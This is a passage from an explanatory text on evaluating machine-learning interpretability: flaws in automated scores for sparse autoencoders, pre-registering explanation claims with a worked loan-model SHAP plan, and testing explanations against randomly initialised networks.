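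Neither the reconstruction term nor the sparsity term rewards a feature for being meaningful. Researchers hope that accurate, sparse reconstruction will recover the concepts the model uses, but nobody has a list of those concepts to check against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial data from 3,200 known directions, some active much more often than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, mostly the frequently active ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

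### How the automated score is computed

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, score a feature in three steps:

1. A language model sees texts that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked, and writes a short description, such as "words expressing kindness".
2. A second language model, the judge, gets the description and a mixture of new texts, some of which activate the feature.
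3. The judge predicts which texts activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions.

The SAE's score is the average over a random sample of its features.

The mix of active and inactive texts affects what a score means. Korznikov and colleagues used 50 active and 50 inactive texts per feature, so guessing scores 0.50 on average. SAEBench uses four texts chosen because they activate the feature and ten random ones. If none of the random texts activates the feature, a judge that always answers "inactive" scores 10/14, or 0.71.

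This method is called detection. In fuzzing, the judge receives texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's activity at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity.

Detection scores are somewhat correlated with human judgement. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compared them with how well people could pick out the one text that did not activate a feature, and found a correlation of 0.50 across 56 features.

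A high score means a feature's activity is easy to describe and predict. The language model may still not use the feature, or may not have learned it at all.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, and in another they used the models as they were before training. As a control, they kept the trained models but replaced each token's input with new random numbers every time the token appeared, which destroyed the information in the text.

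In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models.

A random network has learned no grammar or facts, but it still receives the same numbers whenever the word "Tuesday" appears. An SAE can therefore learn a feature that is active only on "Tuesday". The feature is easy to describe and its activity is easy to predict, so it scores well.

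Heap and colleagues measured how far each feature's activity was spread across different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t log p_t

where p_t is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token t. A feature active on a single token has an entropy of zero. In trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, where researchers expect more abstract features. In random networks it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Entropy alone can't replace the interpretability score, though, because the meaningless control had high entropy throughout.

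The description "active on Tuesday" may be perfectly faithful to the random network, but it would be a mistake to take its high score as evidence that the SAE had found something the network learned. Heap and colleagues claim only that the average score does not establish that SAEs find more in trained networks than in random ones. They do not rule out that SAEs do.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

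- **Frozen decoder:** the feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start (1 means the same direction).
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so what activates each feature is largely a matter of chance. Training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

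| Test | Fully trained SAE | Partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing: identifying a labelled concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing: changing one fact and leaving related facts alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The close results on interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen version, which has more freedom than its name suggests. A direction d with a cosine of 0.8 to its start r can be

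d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where u is any direction at right angles to r. Two unrelated directions among 2,304 numbers typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a learned direction u leaves room for a lot of learning. On the other hand, Korznikov and colleagues used 0.8 to identify matches in their artificial data, and by that standard every soft-frozen direction still matches its random start.

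The interpretability score also depends only on when a feature is active, which the encoder decides. With a soft-frozen decoder, the encoder can learn freely. Freezing a random encoder randomises what the score measures, and only about 30% of the features in that version scored above 0.7. The score can therefore distinguish trained from random components better than the comparison of 0.87 with 0.90 suggests. Its main limitation is that it reveals little about whether the decoder's directions are learned. Still, 30% of 73,728 features is about 22,000, so a researcher could easily find enough convincing examples for a paper in an SAE with a random encoder.

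Probing has a similar weakness. For each concept, the test picks the best feature from the SAE's tens of thousands, so some will fit by luck. At one sparsity level, the frozen encoder scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

### Tests that separate trained from random

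Karvonen and colleagues responded to an early version of the random-network result by training SAEs on Pythia-1B before and after the model itself was trained. The SAEs from the trained network did much better on most tests, including probing and spurious correlation removal. The spurious correlation test starts with a classifier trained on texts in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman. The researchers switch off the SAE features most related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.

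On automated interpretability, however, the trained network scored only slightly higher, which largely agrees with Heap and colleagues. The random network scored higher on targeted probe perturbation, which tests whether switching off the features for one category harms only the classifier for that category. Karvonen and colleagues warn against comparing different networks on such tests. Without an SAE, a classifier using the network's activity directly was 94% accurate on the trained network and 84% on the random one, so some of the lead that the trained network's SAEs had in probing came from the network itself.

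*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) later weakened part of this reply by measuring SAEs repeatedly during training. When the tests switched off 500 features, scores on both spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation fell as training went on, as if an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. With ten features, scores on spurious correlation removal still fell for two of the four SAEs. Probing was more reliable, especially in a version that uses 113 datasets instead of five. The probing evidence is now the more convincing part of the reply, but it doesn't address the partly random SAEs, which Korznikov and colleagues tested on a trained network.

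Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, propose two scores that clearly separate trained SAEs from untrained ones. They use image models and photographs that people have labelled with attributes, such as a bird's striped belly. To compute MATCHScore, they search for up to three features that together are active on the photographs with a given label. Larger SAEs get more matches by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE when comparing SAEs of different sizes.

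The second score, TAPAScore, tests whether the matched features respond when an image editor changes one attribute:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Δ_add is the average change in the features matched to the new attribute, counting "on" as 1 and "off" as 0. Δ_rem is the same average for the old attribute. Suppose the editor changes solid-coloured breasts to spotted ones. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of the pictures and the "solid" features switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. Untrained SAEs and random activity scored close to zero.

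Both scores need human labels for every concept, and nobody can label most of what a language model represents. Klotz and colleagues tested the scores on untrained SAEs but not on soft-frozen ones, which are a harder case. The two scores can also disagree. For one type of SAE on bird photographs, increasing the size improved MATCHScore but sharply reduced TAPAScore, so features can match the labels well without responding to the attribute itself.

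### Choosing between similar SAEs

Researchers usually compare two trained SAEs with small design differences, rather than a trained SAE with a random one, so noise in the score matters more. Chanin scored one SAE five times with different random seeds and got an average interpretability score of 0.839. From the variation between runs, Chanin calculated that two SAEs scored once each should differ by at least 0.016 before anyone treats the difference as real.

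Training adds more noise. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design three times each and compared them on 34 measures. Chanin could confidently distinguish the variants on only seven measures, and automated interpretability was not one of them. On several measures, each of the three training runs produced a different winner. If the four variants were equally good, chance alone would produce three different winners on a given measure 37.5% of the time. A researcher who trained each variant only once would have seen a clear winner and had no reason to doubt it.

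Automated scores also depend on how the scoring is set up. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the collection of texts, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together, these factors accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

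That comparison makes average scores look less stable than they are, because noise in individual features' scores partly cancels out in the average. If a new draw typically moves each feature's score by 0.2, independently of the others, the average over 250 features moves by only about 0.013. The effect of changing the text collection does not cancel out. The average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705 across four collections. Readers therefore can't compare averages from two papers that used different texts, but a researcher who scores both SAEs on the same texts can compare them more reliably.

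Rankings of individual features are much less reliable. With detection and simulation, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another draw about as much as chance would predict, or less. To catch this, van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the scoring with several draws and calculating

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

where σ²_between is the variance between features and σ²_within is the variance of the same feature's score across draws. They treat values below 0.5 as unreliable. Detection, which they found the most stable method overall, reached only 0.18 on one language model and 0.07 on the other.

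### Interpretability and steering

People also choose SAEs for practical uses such as steering, changing a model's behaviour by strengthening a feature while the model generates text. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether SAEs with better interpretability scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six sparsity levels.

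To steer with a feature, they added its direction v to the model's activity x:

x_steered = x + α · m · v

where m sets the scale, for example the feature's highest activity, and α is a strength chosen by trial. A language model then rated the output from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

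Wang and colleagues compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ. The 90 SAEs form 4,005 pairs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also steers better, and disagrees if it steers worse. Ignoring ties,

τ = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

The measured τ was 0.298, which means that the higher-scoring of two SAEs was also the better one for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 95% confidence interval for τ runs from 0.159 to 0.419, which corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs.

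The pairs include SAEs from different language models, though no one would need to choose between those. Within a single model, the average τ was 0.33, or about 66 correct choices in 100. Among SAEs of similar sparsity, it was 0.17, or 58 in 100, and the interval included zero. The link was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54, or 77 in 100) and slightly negative for those with about 520 active features. However, 15 SAEs at each level are too few to show that the link reverses.

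Many features steer badly even in good SAEs, so Wang and colleagues also tried selecting features. They strengthened each one, measured how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens changed, and kept the features with large changes. The average steering score on Gemma-2-2B rose from 0.133 to 0.328, which is still low on a scale that goes up to 2.

The paper reports that the link between interpretability and usefulness vanished after this selection, with a τ of −0.069. But this τ compares interpretability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable SAE's from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gain 100%, so the gains show no link with interpretability, yet the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well. The result shows that interpretability doesn't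 predict how much an SAE will benefit from selection. Finding out whether it still predicts which SAE steers better would require recalculating τ with the scores after selection.

Either way, a researcher who wants an SAE for steering can measure steering directly, and use the interpretability score at best to decide which SAEs to test first.

### Scoring without reading the description

An interpretability score should depend on the description the judge reads. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, tested whether simple rules could score well without using the description or even the text. The main data were fuzzing results for GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE features. A typical test there gives the judge 20 active snippets and five inactive ones, all with some tokens marked.

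Counting the marked tokens is often enough to tell active snippets from inactive ones. In an active snippet, the software marks every token whose activity is at least 30% of the peak. In an inactive snippet, it marks random tokens, and their number is the average number of tokens with any activity in the active snippets, rounded up. Suppose each active snippet has one token that meets the 30% threshold and two with weaker activity. Active snippets then get one mark each and inactive ones get three, so anyone who knows this can answer every question correctly by counting marks.

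Chen measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on active snippets and accuracy on inactive ones. Over 500 features, the counting rule scored 0.969, while the language-model judges, which had the descriptions, scored 0.838. Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring code.

The rule had one advantage, because Chen supplied the number of marks that the inactive snippets carried. In a test Chen pre-registered on 500 new features, a version that had to infer this number from the marks alone scored 0.902, while the judges scored 0.844. It was unclear whether this version also beat the judges on a small set of newer results for a Gemma model.

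The counting rule's high score does not show that the judges were counting too. Chen rebuilt the test so that active and inactive snippets had the same pattern of marks. The rule's score fell to 0.499, but the accuracy of the one original judge that Chen could rerun changed by only 0.001, so that judge had probably been using the descriptions all along. Nobody could have known this from its original score, because a judge that ignored the descriptions could have scored higher.

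Chen also did not show that published orderings were wrong. A pre-registered test examined a different clue, the position of the most active token. That token was in the middle of 91% of the active snippets. A judge called Jev scored 49 features on these snippets and again on longer passages without the clue. Its two rankings correlated at 0.732, while its ranking on the original snippets correlated at only 0.512 with the ranking produced by the clue. By its preset rule, the test did not show that the clue had distorted the ranking.

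This is weak reassurance because the test was not sensitive. When Chen planted a position clue in half of the features, the test missed it in all 200 attempts. A published comparison of two SAEs provides a little more evidence. Their fuzzing scores differed by 0.03, and removing the clues in the marks changed that gap by only 0.004.

Counting cannot affect detection scores, because the judge sees no marks, so this shortcut does not affect the SAEBench results or the comparison with steering. Heap and colleagues relied mainly on fuzzing, but they found a similar overlap between trained and random networks when they used detection.

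Chen proposes that a score should count as evidence about a description only if the judge beats every rule that ignores the description, and loses that advantage when given the wrong description. Judges can come close to this standard. On the passages without the position clue, Jev's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the features' real activity when it was given the right descriptions, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, scored 0.194 and 0.019, but its score with the right descriptions was no better than the score of a rule that was given the best position to guess for each feature.

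## Pre-registering an explanation claim

Pre-registration means recording a hypothesis, the analysis that will test it and the pass mark before seeing the results. If an analyst later swaps an unwelcome explanation for a better-looking one, readers can see the change by comparing the report with the record. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) pre-registered a test of an explanation for one kind of mistake that language models make in mathematics.

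The mistake is a single wrong plus or minus sign in an otherwise correct calculation. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B answered 323 to a problem whose answer was 83, because it wrote one minus where it needed a plus. According to the explanation, a few layers near the end of the network write the sign along one direction, d.

Agarwal and colleagues tested this on five open models and two tasks, determinants of 4 × 4 matrices and integration by parts. They used a first batch of 1,000 solutions, some correct and some with sign errors, to choose the layers, the direction and the pass marks. They held out another 2,253 solutions.

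### What the researchers fixed in advance

The researchers wrote six documents between 31 August and 15 September 2026, one for each model and a second one for Llama. Each document fixed the data split, the layers, the recipe for d, and the predictions with their pass marks. They saved each document and the held-out cases in git, which records successive versions of files, before measuring what happened inside that model on those cases.

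Most of the predictions concern the lead, which is the model's score for the sign it wrote minus its score for the opposite sign. To steer a model, the researchers replaced a layer's activity x with

x − α(x·d)d

where d has length 1. At α = 1 this removes the part of x that lies along d, and at α = 3 it pushes that part twice as far the other way. An error "flips" if the lead falls below zero.

A prediction counted as confirmed if it met its pass mark, as a near miss if it fell short by no more than a margin set in the document, and as a miss otherwise. The percentages in the last row show how many determinant errors flipped at α = 3. They cover only errors in which the lead was positive before steering and, for Qwen, only those in which Qwen also wrote a minus sign.

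| Prediction | Llama | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong sign takes the lead late in the network | Confirmed | Confirmed | Near miss | Near miss | Confirmed |
| The named layers push towards the written sign | Confirmed | Confirmed | Near miss | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Direction d separates minus signs from plus signs | Confirmed | Miss | Near miss | Confirmed | Confirmed (different test) |
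| Removing the direction or the layers weakens the wrong sign | Confirmed | Confirmed | Near miss | Confirmed | Confirmed (no real effect predicted) |
| The same signal affects correct answers as predicted | Confirmed | Confirmed | No pass mark | Confirmed | Confirmed (different test) |
| Steering flips errors | Confirmed, 43.6% (exploratory) | Confirmed, 24.0% | Confirmed, 27.3% | Confirmed, 57.5% | Confirmed, 4.1% (at most 10% predicted) |

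In total, 23 of 29 predictions were confirmed. Gemma's fifth prediction has no verdict because the researchers withdrew its pass mark on the day they registered it, before taking any measurements.

### Gemma's layers and Qwen's miss

The pre-registration document for Gemma named layers 55 and 58, but the held-out data later pointed to layers 58 and 60. Gemma has 62 layers and therefore 1,891 possible pairs, so a researcher who chose a pair afterwards would have a good chance of finding one that looked convincing. Agarwal and colleagues kept the registered pair in the scorecard and accepted four near misses.

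The main text is less strict. It reports Gemma's effects at layers 58 and 60 and describes those layers as fixed on the first batch. It also reports that 72% of Gemma's determinant errors were decided late, but that figure uses an earlier cut-off and excludes cases without a clear lead. The registered test gave 42.9%, below the 50% pass mark.

Even Gemma's one confirmed prediction is doubtful. The scorecard lists 18 flips for steering at the registered layers, but another appendix lists the same number on the same held-out errors for steering at layers 58 and 60, which were chosen later. The confirmed result may therefore come from those later layers.

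Qwen's failed prediction shows why a registration should state the direction of an effect. Its registration predicted that minus signs would score lower than plus signs along d at layers 75 and 78, but they scored higher. Mistral's registration predicted that minus signs would score higher, and they did. If the registrations had predicted only "a separation", both models would have passed.

The total of 23 combines tests of unequal difficulty. The researchers used what they learned from earlier models to set pass marks for later ones. The pass mark for the share of determinant errors decided late was 80% for Phi but only 40% for Mistral. For Llama and Qwen, steering had to reduce the lead but did not have to flip any minimum share of errors. The researchers added Llama's steering test after registration, and Phi's fifth test used errors instead of correct answers. Readers can raise these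 objections because the researchers published the pass marks and results for every model.

### From testable claims to registration forms

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos asked for falsifiable claims about networks. They started with an unfalsifiable example, the claim that neurons that respond to one particular feature are "the foundation" of how a network functions. A weak improvement predicts that such neurons exist, but finding them would show little about whether the network needs them. A better version predicts that removing them lowers accuracy.

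The strongest version of their hypothesis is that removing a neuron that responds to curves will reduce accuracy on round objects, with a larger drop for more selective neurons. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that removing a direction spread across many neurons will reduce accuracy more. As evidence that such tests matter, they cite a well-known "sentiment neuron" whose removal barely affected the network's ability to detect sentiment. Their advice covers what a hypothesis should include, but not when to record it.

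van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, took up the timing. They found only four papers in the main archive of language-processing research that mentioned pre-registration, and drafted lists of questions for different kinds of study. Before analysing a system's errors, for example, researchers would state which errors they expect and how they will sample the outputs. This makes it harder to show only hand-picked examples. They also recommended registered reports, where reviewers accept a study on the strength of its plan. Their case rests on argument and on experience in other fields, and they did not test the forms.

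In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) tried out a two-part pre-registration form. Before training, researchers record the question, features, data and measure of success. Before opening the test data, they record the final model, its seeds and any changes to the plan.

In 90-minute sessions, six PhD students used the pre-registration form while predicting depression in teenagers from survey answers. One had registered a plan to fill in missing values with the mean, later came to prefer the most common value, and kept to the plan. But when asked how they would handle disappointing test results, three described reusing the test data in ways that could bias the results if unreported. The study shows that researchers are tempted to make such choices, but it had no comparison group, so it does not show how much the form helps.

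Hofman and colleagues give an example of a completed pre-registration for a model that predicts who survived the *Titanic*. It mentions feature importance only as an exploratory analysis. A pre-registration for a claim about an explanation needs more entries.

### A sample registration for a SHAP claim

Suppose a lender wants to claim that applicants' age is not among the three most important features in its loan-default model. It could register the following plan.

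| Entry | What the lender writes | Choice it removes |
|---|---|---|
| What we have seen | Last year's model, in which age ranked fifth. No models trained on the new data. | Hiding an earlier search |
| Data | All 10,000 loans in the attached file. Random split with seed 1: 60% training, 20% validation, 20% held-out. Missing values filled with the training median. | Dropping rows or redrawing the split until age falls |
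| Candidate models | Logistic regression, random forest and boosted trees, with the 20 settings listed for each. | Adding another type of model after seeing the rankings |
| Selection | Lowest validation loss. No SHAP values until we have recorded the choice. | Preferring a model for its explanation |
| Tie-break | Among models within 0.001 of the lowest loss, take the first on the list. | Choosing among equally accurate models |
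| Seeds | Retrain the chosen model 25 times, each time on a random 80% of the training rows, with seeds 1 to 25. Report every run. | Reporting the luckiest run |
| Explanation method | Interventional SHAP, in the named software version, applied to the predicted probability. Rank features by average absolute value. | Switching to LIME or another version of SHAP |
| Background and explained rows | 200 training rows drawn with seed 2 as background. Explain 1,000 held-out rows drawn with seed 3. | Redrawing either sample |
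| Claim | Age ranks below third. | Changing the feature or the cut-off |
| Pass mark | True in at least 23 of the 25 runs. | Deciding afterwards what counts as stable |
| If the claim fails | Publish age's rank in all 25 runs and state that the claim failed. Label any later analysis exploratory. | Dropping the result or replacing the claim |

The tie-break matters because many of the 60 candidates could have nearly the same loss. Without a rule, the lender could pick any of them and still say it had selected by accuracy. Fixing the utility before seeing the counterfactuals serves a similar purpose in the loan-refusal example.

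The runs use different training rows because changing only the seed has no effect on some models. The claim would pass about 10% of the time if age ranked below third in 80% of such runs, and about 99% of the time if it did so in 98% of them. A lender that wanted to accept less stable rankings could set a lower pass mark, but it would have to declare it in advance.

Passing would support a claim only about models chosen and trained in this way, because age might rank higher in the other candidates. To check whether age ranks low in most good models, the lender could register a second test covering every candidate whose loss is within a stated margin of the lowest.

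### Exploration

Gelman and Loken, who described the forking-paths problem, doubted that they could pre-register most of their own work, because their best hypotheses came from looking at data. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) raises a similar worry. It cites a study of a multilingual language model that found, among other things, that knowledge transferred best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have listed all their findings beforehand.

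The usual reply is that exploratory work needs no registration if researchers label it exploratory. Søgaard and colleagues answer that registered work may then seem more trustworthy, which would push students towards safe hypotheses. They propose requiring registration only for confirmatory research where mistakes could have serious consequences, such as research on medical or legal systems.

That seems a reasonable compromise for explanations too. An analyst debugging a model should look at as many explanations as possible, but a lender that tells a regulator that age hardly matters is making a claim that other people will rely on. The sign-error study allowed both, since the researchers explored the first batch freely and their plan did not stop them from reporting Gemma's layer 60.

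### Plans written after the results

A dishonest lender could run the whole search, find a model that ranks age low, and then "pre-register" that model. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nothing can prevent this.

Honest researchers can also register predictions too late. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) bases its claims on 88 registered predictions. Of these, 83 were registered before their results and two after, and the order is unclear for the other three. The researchers also wrote two rules for classifying results when those results already existed.

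Most studies reuse public datasets, which makes the problem worse. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reply that researchers can usually still register a study if the dataset exists but the system's outputs do not. For a SHAP claim, the outputs are the trained models and their SHAP values. Registration works only if the lender has not already produced these, and outsiders can't check that.

A stronger safeguard is to test the claim on data that does not exist yet. The lender could register its plan in December and apply it to loans whose outcomes become known the following year. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) point to a similar standard for language models, in which researchers test their plan on the first suitable model released after they register it.

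### Registering an automated search

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, a tendency to let an irrelevant number influence an estimate. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could try hundreds of combinations and then register only one, so Vaccaro's preregistration form includes a question about how many prompts and models the researcher tried during development.

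For AutoML, the plan has to list every type of model and range of settings the software may try, how the data will be prepared, the measure to be optimised, the seed, the stopping rule and the rule for choosing the final model. Registering only "we will use the best model" is not enough. Listing all this is less work than it sounds, because the software needs most of the information anyway and the lender can register the configuration file.

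Keeping to such a plan is harder. Xu and Chen registered four studies of the prompts and settings around language models, some of which used a program that searches for better prompts. In the third study, they changed when some searches stopped or restarted, so nobody knows what the registered code would have selected. In the fourth, they had promised to record digital fingerprints of the prompts before a certain stage but did not. They recognised this deviation only after they knew the results, and then labelled every result in that study descriptive. A lender whose AutoML run crashes overnight would face the same problem as in the third study, so its plan should say what happens after a crash.

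### What a timestamp proves

Xu and Chen also concede that the registration times of their first three studies are recorded only in their own private repository. They published a hash of each plan, a short code computed from the plan's file that changes if the file is edited. Readers can use the hash to check that the published plan is the registered one, but not to check when the researchers wrote it. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) likewise offers its file times "as a record, not as proof".

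An outside service can supply the missing date. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes at four stages with the Open Science Framework, a public registry. GitHub's log shows that the first protocol for *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) reached the code-hosting site about an hour and a half before the model outputs did.

An outside timestamp shows only that the plan existed by a certain time. The results could already have existed on a private computer. A lender could also register 20 private plans, each naming a different model, and later publish only one that succeeded. The lender would be as likely to get a ranking it liked as if it had searched those 20 models without registering. A regulator could prevent this selective publication by requiring lenders to make every registration public from the start.

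### Registration and faithfulness

Registration limits the choice of explanations, but it does not make an explanation method faithful. Suppose a developer registers the claim that a guided backpropagation map of a bird classifier will fall mostly on the bird. The claim could pass honestly on the first attempt, and it might also have passed for a network with random weights. The plan fixed the method, the images and the pass mark, but the test could not tell whether the network had learned anything about birds. (Held-out images alone would not reveal this either.)

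In the sign-error study, the conclusion about Phi depended on which tests the researchers registered. Phi passed the test of whether its errors were decided late, and the named layers pushed towards the written sign. With only those two tests, the researchers could have reported a fully confirmed explanation of where Phi's sign errors come from. But they also registered a test that removed the named layers' contribution, and the lead fell by only 0.19 on average, compared with a typical lead of about 17.8. Phi seems to write the sign across about 15 layers, so the named layers contribute to the answer but don't decide it on their own.

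## Testing explanation claims on held-out data and against random networks

A developer can honestly pass a preregistered test and still learn nothing from it, because a random network might also have passed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers treat every explanation as a statistical estimate, report its uncertainty, and check whether the same method finds something similar in a network that has learned nothing.

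### A dead salmon and an untrained language model

The title refers to a brain-imaging experiment. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small volumes, called voxels, and tested each for a difference in signal between photographs and rest. At a threshold of p < 0.001, chance alone should produce about eight false positives, and they found 16, some of them in a cluster inside the brain cavity. After they corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a threshold of 0.25. (People often cite the study as proof that brain scans are unreliable, but as *Go Figure* (2025) points out, its message was only that researchers should make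 this correction.)

Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random numbers in place of its learned weights. They fed it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its internal activity over each sentence. Several of the main patterns in that activity correlated with whether the review was positive. A probe, a small classifier trained on a network's internal activity, also did better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it had not been trained on.

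The salmon's active voxels were noise, and a second scan would probably have shown different ones. The probe, by contrast, would probably succeed on new reviews too. Even in a random network, a word such as "terrible" produces much the same numbers wherever it occurs, as with the "Tuesday" features that sparse autoencoders find in such networks, and "terrible" is more common in negative reviews. Correcting for multiple tests or testing on new sentences would therefore not show that the network had learned nothing.

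### Four ways for an explanation to fail

Méloux and colleagues define an explanation as a simplified model that answers questions about a network. The researcher chooses which questions matter and how much (μ), what form the explanation may take (E), and how to measure a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over questions q drawn from μ, of D(the network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

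For a loan model, the questions might be how much each prediction would change if one feature were set to its average. The explanation might be a list with one number per feature, and D might be the difference between the change predicted from that list and the actual change. People can reasonably disagree about these choices, but once someone has made them, the smallest possible error is a fact about the network.

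A revision of the paper in November 2026 distinguishes four kinds of failure:

- **Estimation error:** the researcher has too few data. SHAP values averaged over 50 applicants may differ from the average over 5,000.
- **Misspecification:** no explanation of the permitted form fits the network. For example, no list of image patches can explain why a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro".
- **Non-identifiability:** several explanations fit the evidence equally well, and more evidence of the same kind will not separate them.
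- **Mismatch between measurement and claim:** the researcher measures one thing and claims another. A probe may show that a layer's activity contains information about grammar, while the paper claims that the network uses it.

Méloux and colleagues regard non-identifiability as the main cause of unstable and contradictory explanations. They want researchers to state their three choices and report a range of explanations with its uncertainty. If two explanations fit equally well, researchers should report both.

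This proposal conflicts with a common hope among researchers who try to reverse-engineer networks, which is to find the one true algorithm inside. Méloux and colleagues think the right explanation depends on its purpose. Other researchers go further and care little about uniqueness as long as an explanation is useful. Neel Nanda and colleagues, for example, would judge interpretability methods by their success on well-chosen practical tasks. In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reply that success on one task carries over to another only if the first task rules out explanations that would fail on the second.

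A second explanation that fits equally well might give a different reason for a model's decisions. This is a problem for a lender that tells a regulator why its model rejects applicants, though an engineer who uses an explanation only under the conditions in which it has worked can probably ignore it.

### One trained network against 100 random ones

To test whether an explanation reflects anything the network learned, Méloux and colleagues apply the same method to B random versions of the network. They score every result with the same measure T, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate

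p = (1 + the number of random networks with T at least as high as the trained network's) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks do as well as the trained one, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest value possible with 100 random networks.

They tried this on three kinds of probe. To probe for sentiment in film reviews, they used 1,000 sentences and the ordinary, trained BERT. Probes on every layer did much better than random guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. Each probe learned from 900 sentences, each represented by 768 numbers, so its accuracy may have been too low to reveal a difference, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.

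For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only probes on BERT's middle layers beat probes on the random networks. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it is already in the input words and survives a pass through random layers.

The last probe used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time, the researchers kept the trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network, and randomised only the layers that follow. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the network the gap was about 25 standard deviations. (A small gap can be that many standard deviations wide if the random networks hardly differ from one another.)

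What the test can show depends on which parts of the network are randomised. Because the embeddings were fixed, the test measured what the layers added. If the researchers had randomised the embeddings too, the trained network's advantage would also have included the knowledge of geography stored there. Méloux and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report which kind of random network they used.

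At a 5% threshold, up to one random network in 20 will still pass a test against fully random networks, so the paper's claim that no dead-salmon results can remain is slightly too strong. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately also raises the chance of a false positive, as the many tests did in the salmon study. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, which gives 0.0042. A test with 100 random networks can never produce a p-value that low; it would take 239. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network solves the problem with fewer random networks.

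Passing the test shows that training affected the score, but not that the network uses the information the probe detected or that another trained network would contain it.

### What to hold out

Researchers often say that they checked an explanation on held-out data, but what they held out determines which mistakes they could have found.

| What is new in the test | What a failed test reveals | What the test can miss |
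|---|---|---|
| Rows | The result depended on which cases the analyst explained | A search among models |
| Training data or seed | The explanation belongs to one model and not to the data | A method that misdescribes every model in the same way |
| Changes to inputs or internal parts | The explanation misdescribes the computation | Other good models that work differently |

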